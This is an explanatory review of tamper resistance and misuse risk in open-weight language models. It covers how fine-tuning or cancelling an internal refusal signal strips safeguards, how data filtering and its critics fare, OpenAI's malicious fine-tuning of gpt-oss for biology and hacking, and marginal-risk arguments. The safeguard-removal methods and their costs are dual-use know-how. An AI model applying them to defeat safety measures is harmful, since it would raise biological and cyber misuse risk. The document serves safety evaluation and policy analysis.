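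The method of tampering affected the quality of the answers. Fine-tuning lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Cancelling the internal signal associated with refusing, which involves no training, caused almost no loss. Multiple-choice scores showed no damage from either method, so a tester who relied on them alone would have missed the difference.

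### Removing the knowledge instead

All the defences so far are meant to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data leaves less for an attacker to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. One version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

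The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the WMDP biology questions. The original questions were a poor test because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

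The team then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models still had much less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues report that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best defences that developers add after training. Harmless fine-tuning, the test that TAR failed, had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. It quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous material.

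Filtered models can still use hazardous text that someone supplies in the prompt, though, and no safeguard held up when supplied text was combined with fine-tuning. Even with that text, a filtered model may be worse at research than an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberately wrong information about biological threats to the later part of the filtered models' training. This did not strengthen the safeguard and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them enough vocabulary to guess better.

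Filtering seems to work for large bodies of technical knowledge, which a model has to learn from particular documents, but it works poorly for toxic language or willingness to help with crimes, which take little specialised knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that even within biology, filtering failed for narrower topics and had little effect in gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering is the most promising safeguard, but it may therefore do little about hacking, the ability that has improved fastest in open-weight models.

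The 10,000-step figure comes from the defence's developers, so the earlier lesson applies to it too. Stephen Casper, who led the review of the field, also co-led the filtering experiments. Other teams have since reported more mixed results.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports the main claim that filtering resists fine-tuning better than unlearning does. The experiments used models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared how much fine-tuning an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the attacker needed 13 times as much data after individual hazardous words and word fragments were removed from the training data as after a common unlearning method was applied. When whole documents were removed, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much data as after unlearning. This is far below the factor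 of 10 that O'Brien and colleagues found, although the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different unlearning methods and measures of success.

In the same experiments, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their original training. This was true of both approaches, though unlearning weakened faster. If the trend continues, filtering will protect the largest models less well than the small ones in these studies.

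Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rewrote some of the weights in the models O'Brien and colleagues had published so that every answer stayed the same but the models learned at a different speed. They then fine-tuned each version three times on hazardous biology questions, for 293 steps each time.

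| Model | Accuracy on the questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no tamper resistance once testers allow for such rewriting. The first column supports this conclusion, since the filtered model caught up completely. But a model can do well on its training questions by memorising them, so the second column, where the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to 6, matters more. Three runs with a spread of around five points are too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real.

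The slowed model is less relevant to security, because an attacker would use whichever version learns fastest. It does show that slow recovery by itself is poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Rosati and colleagues also prove a more general point. Let $\theta_t$ be a model's weights after $t$ steps of an attacker's training, and let $L(\theta_t)$ be its error on the hazardous task. The recovery time is the first step at which the error falls to some level $\epsilon$:

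$$\tau = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\}$$

They construct an example in which the released model contains no information about the task, by a standard mathematical definition, and still recovers in one step. A model's lack of information about a task therefore can't guarantee that it will learn the task slowly. The example is artificial and doesn't show that real filtered models recover that fast. The experiment was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues ran, so both results could hold. Filtering could slow an attacker less at the start than it seemed to and still leave gaps in what the model knows later.

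Some researchers are trying to strengthen filtering. *DETER* (2026) combines it with training that suppresses a subject while the model is first learning. The experiments used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The combination made fine-tuning harder and damaged general ability less than suppression alone did. The largest model had about one billion weights, and the experiments do not establish that the method would work for hazardous knowledge or in larger models.

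### What tampering costs an attacker

The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is a poor guide to whom it would deter. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can run 100 steps already has the computers, software and skill to run several thousand more. The money, time, data and expertise needed to remove the safeguard are better measures.

A student could afford the computing needed to fine-tune a small model. Casper and colleagues think that thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That looks a little low for the filtered models, since the fine-tuning by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates $200.

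Larger models would cost more to tamper with. If the price rose in proportion to size, the same number of steps on a model with 690 billion weights would cost $10,000 to $20,000. This estimate could be too high, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, or too low, if larger models needed more steps. According to the forum post, nobody had rigorously studied how the cost of tampering changes with size. An attacker may also have to pay for several failed attempts.

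Good training data could be a bigger obstacle, at least for filtered models. Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to remove refusals, but restoring missing knowledge takes far more. The WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help, although they note that nobody knows how the effort put into such data relates to its effect.

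The need for expertise to check the results also protects filtered models. Anyone can see when a model has stopped refusing, but a novice who has tried to teach a filtered model virology can't easily tell whether its answers are now correct. Testing them in a laboratory would be slow and dangerous.

However, only one person has to pay these costs if that person then publishes the modified model. A safeguard that costs $20,000 to remove would stop most individuals from removing it themselves, but it no longer protects the public once someone pays to remove it and publishes the result.

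The deterrent effect also depends on the attacker's other expenses. A few hundred dollars might discourage someone who wants to write scam emails, because the emails earn little and other tools can write them. A group paying for a laboratory, equipment and staff to make a biological weapon would hardly notice another $20,000. A safeguard would deter that group only if removing it required something the group couldn't buy, such as the expertise it wanted from the model.

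## Estimating the worst case by fine-tuning a model for harm

A worst-case estimate describes how dangerous a model could become if someone removed its safeguards, whereas tests of tamper resistance measure how hard they are to remove. To make the estimate, evaluators act as the attacker before release. They fine-tune the model to be as good as possible at something like virology or hacking, then measure the result. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

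The two kinds of test can give opposite impressions of the same model. If anyone can remove the model's refusals for a few dollars but it contains little dangerous knowledge, the safeguard test looks alarming while the worst-case estimate looks reassuring.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The most detailed public example is the gpt-oss study, which Wallace and colleagues published on August 5, 2025. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of $1 million or more. They also assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since someone who could would have much less need for OpenAI's weights.

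To simulate an attacker, OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models. It trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One stage rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The team then trained one version to specialise in biology, with practice at using a web browser, and another to specialise in hacking. Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms and released neither version.

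They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracked at the time, because the model was not close to the threshold and they thought a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and hacking. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them.

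### Better answers in biology, but weak laboratory troubleshooting

The biology version did well on written questions but badly at working out why an experiment had failed. The table combines results from the study and the gpt-oss model card.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
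| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below the experts |

The released model scored zero on the long written questions because it refused to answer them. Once the refusals were gone, the model exceeded the expert score, so testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

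Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice questions and lower on the other tests. In the model card, OpenAI reports a higher score for o3 on the multiple-choice questions too, so the two models were about equal there. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly equal to Kimi K2 on those questions and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench it clearly beat all three of the other open-weight models, but so did gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning.

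Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker with far less than $1 million could probably get much of that improvement, since removing refusals is cheap and search tools are widely available.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, also tested the model. On four automated tests, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI's summary, the model was generally better than DeepSeek but below o3 in "reliability and depth".

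SecureBio finished its evaluation before Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI then compared those models with gpt-oss in its own tests and found them competitive. The outside evidence therefore supports the comparison with o3 and DeepSeek, but the claim that other open-weight models had caught up depends on OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had made a difference, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had its biology data halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

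Halving the data therefore had no clear effect. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because a model can still learn a subject from half the documents. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they didn't try restoring the filtered documents, which they list among the things that might have produced a more capable model.

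### Little improvement in hacking

The hacking version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text. It did slightly better than the original model on professional-level challenges it had not seen in training, but the difference was small enough to be chance. It scored three percentage points below o3.

The team also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper suggests that some attempts succeeded when the testers gave the model hints, while the model card says that none did.

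The training achieved so little partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals couldn't help. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising ideas, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general skills of this kind, and a few hundred more puzzles didn't fix the remaining weaknesses.

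Wallace and colleagues tried other approaches, including training on a stronger model's solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also simply keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, the team fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $P(k)$ is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, and $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt. If the exponent $\alpha$ is 1, every attempt is independent. If it is lower, later attempts add less because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

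If $p$ were 10%, for example, independent attempts would reach a 75% chance of success after 14 tries. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it would take about 174. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts, which the team calls a naive estimate. OpenAI's standard test uses only 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 may be far outside the range of the data.

Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. A group searching open-source code for flaws can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, but repeated failures on a company's live network would probably give the attacker away. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since 367 attempts at $10 each would total less than $4,000.

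### How far to trust the conclusion

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned models did not reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) had commented on the method beforehand and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures and creating TroubleshootingBench.

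METR (2025) made 17 of those recommendations and published an account of its review. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether releasing the model was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says these conditions did not change its conclusions.

The older o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests then in use. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting, so a verdict that a similar model was still below High depended heavily on that test. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI thought that would leave a major gap. The results on TroubleshootingBench make the verdict more convincing, since its procedures were not available online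 and the models still fell short.

OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share them or explain how it chose them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to reaching them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several reasons a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small and incomplete, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also basic, and other researchers have had better results from systems that keep track of progress and divide a long attack among several AI agents.

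*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper experiment in better elicitation, which improved an AI agent's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges by more than 40% relative to its starting score. The experiment used eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, or the equivalent, which would cost about $24 at $3 an hour. This result makes it risky to assume that fine-tuning for hacking rarely helps. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because a different agent on different challenges may have had more room to improve.

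Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. Most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and some scores were uncertain by several points. The tests also scored the model alone, although OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps novices.

Trials with people address that last problem more directly. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only ordinary internet search. But the trial measured only answers to questions, and someone who can answer them may still fail in a laboratory.

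The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but tested the others as released, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That bias strengthens OpenAI's argument that the release added little marginal risk, but it doesn't show that the model's absolute level of ability was safe.

### Why the estimate ages

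Finding that a model was less capable than o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but it would offer little reassurance about a model released now. In Amazon's (2026) comparison of its open-weight model, Ergo, with other models, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computing tasks. GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model much newer than o3, scored 13.1%. These coding results don't measure hacking directly. But gpt-oss lacked persistence and competent use of tools on the simulated networks, and newer open-weight models have much more of both, so malicious fine-tuning would start with a much more capable model.

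Old weights can also become more useful without any change to the model. A program that watched the time limits and kept notes might prevent some of gpt-oss's failures, and a stronger model could plan the attack and give gpt-oss the simpler steps. Tencent's better tools, for example, raised GLM-5.1's score on CyberGym by about 15 percentage points. Most attackers would switch to a newer model if they could, so these improvements matter most when the newer model is closed, too expensive to run or less willing to help.

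Tse and colleagues want developers to treat malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release, and to repeat tests when the training methods, tools or form of release change. A big company can afford to repeat OpenAI's experiment on a much larger model. At the rental price used earlier for Nvidia's Kimi K2.5 recipe, $1 million would rent 256 chips for about 55 days.

Some later studies of this kind concern specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to design a dangerous virus and can fine-tune such a model on public data. Developers had tried to prevent this by leaving hazardous sequences out of the training data, but in some cases fine-tuning quickly restored the missing knowledge. The paper also reports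 that the models may already contain useful signals that a simple statistical method can extract.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* uses fine-tuning to test the same defence in models of genetic sequences. This matters for worst-case estimates because an attacker could use a specialised biology model alongside a general one. OpenAI's study tested gpt-oss with a browser but not with a specialised biology model.

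### Choosing the attacker

The worst case depends on the attacker. Tse and colleagues describe four types of actor, and the last column of the table lists a suggested test for each.

| Actor | What they can do | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model unchanged and copy published jailbreaks | The released model and popular derivatives, with easily available tools |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on one machine with public software | Cheap fine-tuning, with several attempts |
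| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and build tools around the model | Longer training, specialist tools and long running times |
| Well-resourced actors | Use expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's | Malicious fine-tuning with the developer's own methods |

Zhang's attacker profile instead rates six attributes, each on a scale of four or five tiers. The money scale draws on what past attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million.

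OpenAI's hypothetical attacker falls in Zhang's $1 million to $10 million band, along with the Conti ransomware group. Such an attacker would have far more money than most known terrorists, but one private group, Aum Shinrikyo, had much more.

An attacker's budget alone is a poor guide to how a model could help them. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone with less than $1,000, has access to a university laboratory and has been planning for months. Another is a gang of five criminals with up to $1 million, rented equipment and a week to make a profit. The graduate already knows the biology, so an evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning and practical problems. The criminals know less about their targets and would benefit more from research and technical explanations.

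The profile also determines how a test should run. A test might allow the model five attempts to represent an attacker in a hurry, or a hundred to represent one with time and money. Zhang suggests giving the model hints that represent what the attacker already knows, so that the model doesn't fail at a step the attacker could do alone. The hints in OpenAI's simulated networks can do this. A model that succeeds only when given a rough plan may be of little use to a novice but very useful to a professional hacker.

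The two schemes differ on how rare the ability to change a model is. Zhang puts people who manipulate weights directly in "Expert", the fourth of five tiers of technical skill. Tse and colleagues expect that skilled developers can do this with one machine and public software. The tampering experiments support Tse and colleagues on removing refusals from small models, but teaching the largest models new and dangerous skills is closer to Zhang's description.

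### How one person's fine-tuning helps others

Neither the graduate nor the criminal gang in Zhang's examples has the skill to fine-tune a model, but both could download one that somebody else had fine-tuned. They would still need any tools the model was trained to use, which its makers could also publish, and a computer that can run it. Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model, which has 816 billion weights, can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

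A novice who downloads a model trained in virology still lacks laboratory experience, equipment and materials. In hacking, the model can do more of the work itself, so a good fine-tuned model could bring an unskilled user closer to what the person who fine-tuned it can do.

An evaluator needs to consider two people, the one who modifies the model and the one who uses it. In a realistic test, a well-funded team would fine-tune the model, and evaluators would then see what novices could accomplish with it. OpenAI did something close to this fine-tuning, but its published results are mostly scores from automated tests.

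The person who modifies the model may not intend any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the new weights. The review excluded this case because the company could have more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. This is a serious omission, because a start-up might have better biological data than OpenAI, a good commercial reason to use it, and no reason to hide the result. An attacker with little money could then download a model that cost millions to improve.

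### Whether the worst case has a ceiling

Like other tampering tests, malicious fine-tuning sets only a lower bound on what attackers could do with a model. If $\hat{H}$ is the evaluator's best result, and $H_t(B)$ is the best that an attacker with budget $B$ could achieve with the methods and tools available $t$ years after release, then

$$\hat{H} \le H_0(B) \le H_t(B)$$

as long as the evaluator stayed within the same budget and the test measured success correctly. The first gap is what the evaluator missed. The second is what people discover later.

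Evidence can still suggest that the first gap is small. In OpenAI's hacking tests, several quite different methods each added four percentage points or less. In biology, having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help. If skilled people keep trying new approaches and none works, a large undiscovered improvement becomes less likely. But one company did most of this work over a short period with its own training system, and a team with different methods might find something that company overlooked.

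Attackers can often work around even physical or technical limits. OpenAI notes that gpt-oss handles only text, which makes it less useful for laboratory work that relies on visual information. An attacker could partly get around this by asking another model to describe a photograph and passing the description to gpt-oss, though some detail would be lost.

A developer can allow for what it can't measure by leaving a safety margin. If $T$ is the level of ability it considers unacceptable and $m$ is the margin, it would release the model only if

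$$\hat{H} + m < T$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is 50% success on a set of tasks and the fine-tuned model reaches 38%. The model passes by 12 points, but an improvement in tools as large as Tencent's, about 15 points, would put it over the limit. A developer that expected such improvements would need a wider margin or a less capable model.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose the margin $m$, particularly for weights that will remain available for years. A developer could at least publish the limit, the test result and the margin, so that outsiders could debate whether the margin was wide enough. Outsiders cannot do this for gpt-oss because OpenAI has not published its biology thresholds.

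### Whether worst cases exaggerate the danger

Critics can reasonably object that hardly anyone resembles the attacker in these studies. Most terrorists have had little money, and a group with $1 million and a team of machine learning experts might have easier ways to do harm. The tests also leave out many difficulties a real attacker would face, such as buying materials without attracting attention.

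An example with invented numbers shows how large the exaggeration could be. Suppose that 1,000 unskilled people would like to cause a disaster. With the released model, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. With a maliciously fine-tuned copy, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of disasters is 0.01 if nobody publishes such a copy and 0.1 if somebody does and everyone uses it. If there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes one, the overall expectation is

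$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.019$$

A developer would overstate the expected harm about fivefold if it reported only the worst case, 0.1, and understate it by almost half if it tested only the released model and reported 0.01.

The objection that worst-case tests exaggerate risk is strongest when a test gives an alarming result. Such a result shows that serious misuse is possible, but the developer still has to estimate how many people would attempt it and what other obstacles they would face. Exaggeration makes a reassuring result more convincing, because if a well-funded team can't make the model dangerous, a team with less money is unlikely to do so using the same methods.

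Estimates of likelihood are also limited because they usually rely on past attacks. Few groups have had both the desire to kill large numbers of people and the expertise to do it. A model that supplied some of that expertise could increase the number of such groups, and the historical record would be slow to reflect the increase.

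## Comparing a release with what is already available

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists. A model can look alarming in a worst-case test but add little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI relied partly on this point when it compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. People who disagree about a release often disagree about how to measure its marginal risk.

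### Marginal risk and how to estimate it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other reference point. In symbols, let $A$ be the set of tools people can already use, and let $R(A)$ be the harm to expect from them. The marginal risk of releasing model $m$ is

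$$\Delta(m) = R(A \cup \{m\}) - R(A)$$

How much a release adds depends on which alternatives the assessor includes in $A$. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds a lot if the alternative is a search engine, but almost nothing if a dozen similar models are already public.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
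2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, including laws.
4. Gather evidence of what open-weight models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this, some of them free, and defenders could run the same tools on their own software first. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to find flaws.

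Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Such images existed long before open-weight image models, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 of them. But open-weight models let someone fine-tune a copy to depict a particular person and pass it to people with no technical skill, some of whom could run it on a phone. Developers of closed image generators could block requests for such images. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop the general models from spreading, but still worth acting against the specialised copies and the images.

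Kapoor and colleagues' low 2024 estimate for software flaws is now out of date. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in models would not shift the balance much between attack and defence. In October 2026, Ament, Edelman and colleagues reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* how cheaply GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox. The 2024 estimate may have been right at the time. Because Kapoor and colleagues wrote down their assumptions, readers can see which ones to check again.

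Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong. A study that never measured the baseline can't show whether open-weight models raise the risk.

The framework's creators acknowledge that it has no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover threats nobody has thought of yet. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a US government report from 2024, called measuring marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly.

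### The argument for release

The usual argument for releasing a model on these grounds has four premises:

1. People can already use something as capable as the new model.
2. Someone who wants to cause harm can use it about as easily, cheaply and privately as the new model.
3. The tests that found them equally capable got the best out of both.
4. If a release adds little to what is available, it adds little to the total harm.

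If all four are true, the release adds little harm. Tse and colleagues similarly consider the added risk minimal when a model merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible. They also note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

Amazon's Ergo is a strong example for the argument. When Amazon published its weights on December 1, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost four weeks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Ergo 323 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 on an index of general ability. Neither developer can monitor people who run the weights themselves, so an attacker who already had Kimi K3.1 Pro gained little from Ergo.

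Two models with the same average score can succeed at different tasks. Suppose each solves 30 of 100 harmful tasks, but only 20 of those tasks are the same. Someone with both models can solve 40. An assessor therefore has to compare the models task by task, at least for the tasks in the threat model.

### A closed model is a different kind of alternative

The argument is much weaker when the only equally capable model is closed. In the earlier invented example, a model succeeded at a harmful task in 2% of attempts behind its developer's filters, and the same weights succeeded in 40% as an unfiltered download. Publishing the weights would multiply the success rate by 20, although a capability test would show no difference between the two versions.

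Published comparisons can mislead readers. CAISI tested closed models such as GPT-5.5 without their usual filters, so GLM-5.2's lower scores don't show that a criminal could already get more help from GPT-5.5.

But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards fail too. If a jailbreak raised the closed model's success rate to 20%, publishing the weights would only double that rate. The marginal risk therefore depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work and how quickly its developer catches people who get past them. Outsiders can test the safeguards, but they mostly can't test how quickly the developer catches misuse.

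The comparison also depends on the kind of task. Kapoor and colleagues note that searching for security flaws is often legitimate, so the provider of a closed model may struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate user. In 2024 this was a good reason to think an open release added little risk, but it is a weaker one now that some closed models broadly refuse such work, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's tests.

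Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models, and would reserve the most intensive checks for open-weight models that surpass them. This seems to be the wrong baseline, because an open-weight model can trail every leading closed model and still be far better than anything an attacker could previously download. Kimi K3 was in this position in July, when UK AISI and CAISI placed it well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

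### Testing the baseline as hard as the new model

Marginal risk is a difference between two results, so an error in either one changes it. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its new model for hacking and it scores 50% on a set of tasks. The best existing open-weight model scores 35% as released, so the new one seems to add 15 percentage points. If the same fine-tuning would raise the older model's score to 48%, the true difference is only 2 points. These numbers are invented, but Tencent's tools raised GLM-5.1's score by a similar amount.

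The opposite mistake, putting more effort into the older model than into the new one, is more dangerous because it makes the release look harmless when it isn't. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to make this mistake, or at least not to look for it. OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so its comparison erred in the safer direction.

Testers can also get the baseline wrong by using an outdated one. The studies of biological weapons that Kapoor and colleagues cite found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information they would need. The March 2026 trial that Zhang describes found that AI models gave novices a large advantage. A developer who still relied on the older result would badly underestimate what models add to a search engine. However, the newer result doesn't show that one more model would add much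 to those already available.

### How small additions become large ones

Small increases in risk can add up to a total that nobody would have approved in a single release, even if each increase is measured perfectly. In another invented example, the best open-weight model succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts, and developers agree to release any model that beats the best one available by no more than 5 percentage points. Ten successive releases could each add 4 points without breaking this rule, bringing the success rate to 50%.

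If $h_0$ is the success rate at the start and $h_n$ the rate after $n$ releases, the separate additions sum to the whole increase:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - h_{i-1}) = h_n - h_0$$

A limit on each addition therefore puts no limit on the total, as long as releases continue.

The harm can also grow faster than the success rate. Suppose an attack requires three such tasks in a row, and success at one doesn't affect the others. At 10% per task, the whole attack works 0.1% of the time. The first release raises the rate per task to 14%, which adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the success rate of the whole attack. The tenth raises the rate per task from 46% to 50%, which adds almost 3 points, although a test of single tasks showed the same 4-point increase for all ten releases.

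A fixed baseline avoids this problem. If the developers compared every model with the original 10% and allowed no more than 20 percentage points above it, the sixth release, at 34%, would fail. OpenAI's threshold for biology keeps its baseline fixed at 2021.

### What defenders of open release reply

One objection to a fixed baseline is that it ignores what the public can already download. By the sixth release in the example, that includes a model that succeeds 30% of the time. Withholding the new model would prevent only the harm added by the last 4 percentage points, and researchers and companies would lose everything they could have done with it. If a competitor is about to publish a similar model, withholding would prevent even less harm.

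The argument that a release adds little risk beyond what is already available is a good one for any single decision. But every developer can make it, and each can be correct, without any limit on the total risk added by a series of releases. Limiting that total requires a rule that applies to all developers, because marginal risk measures only what one release changes.

Another reply is that defences improve between releases, which Kapoor and colleagues include in their fifth step. In the example, if software companies fix flaws fast enough, a 50% model may do less damage at the end than a 10% model would have done at the start. Ten small releases also give people more warning than one large jump. Whether defences improve fast enough depends on the threat. Browsers update themselves within days or weeks, but there is no comparable way to protect people against a virus.

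The most important reply is that open-weight models also help defenders. The best-known case is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against an intrusion. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, to look for flaws in code. In the formula for marginal risk, a release that prevents more harm than it causes has a negative $\Delta$.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, makes this case and then reconsiders it. Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its weights were released there was little public sign of unusual damage. October then brought so many serious security flaws that people named it "Black October". Lambert still mostly stood by the argument,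 believing that open models help to balance attack and defence, but was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Few reported attacks in the month after a release is weak evidence that the release is safe, because attackers need time to learn a new tool and victims need time to notice an attack. A rise in disclosed flaws is also hard to interpret. Some of the new flaws were found because defenders were looking harder, and which models people used to find them can't be determined from a count.

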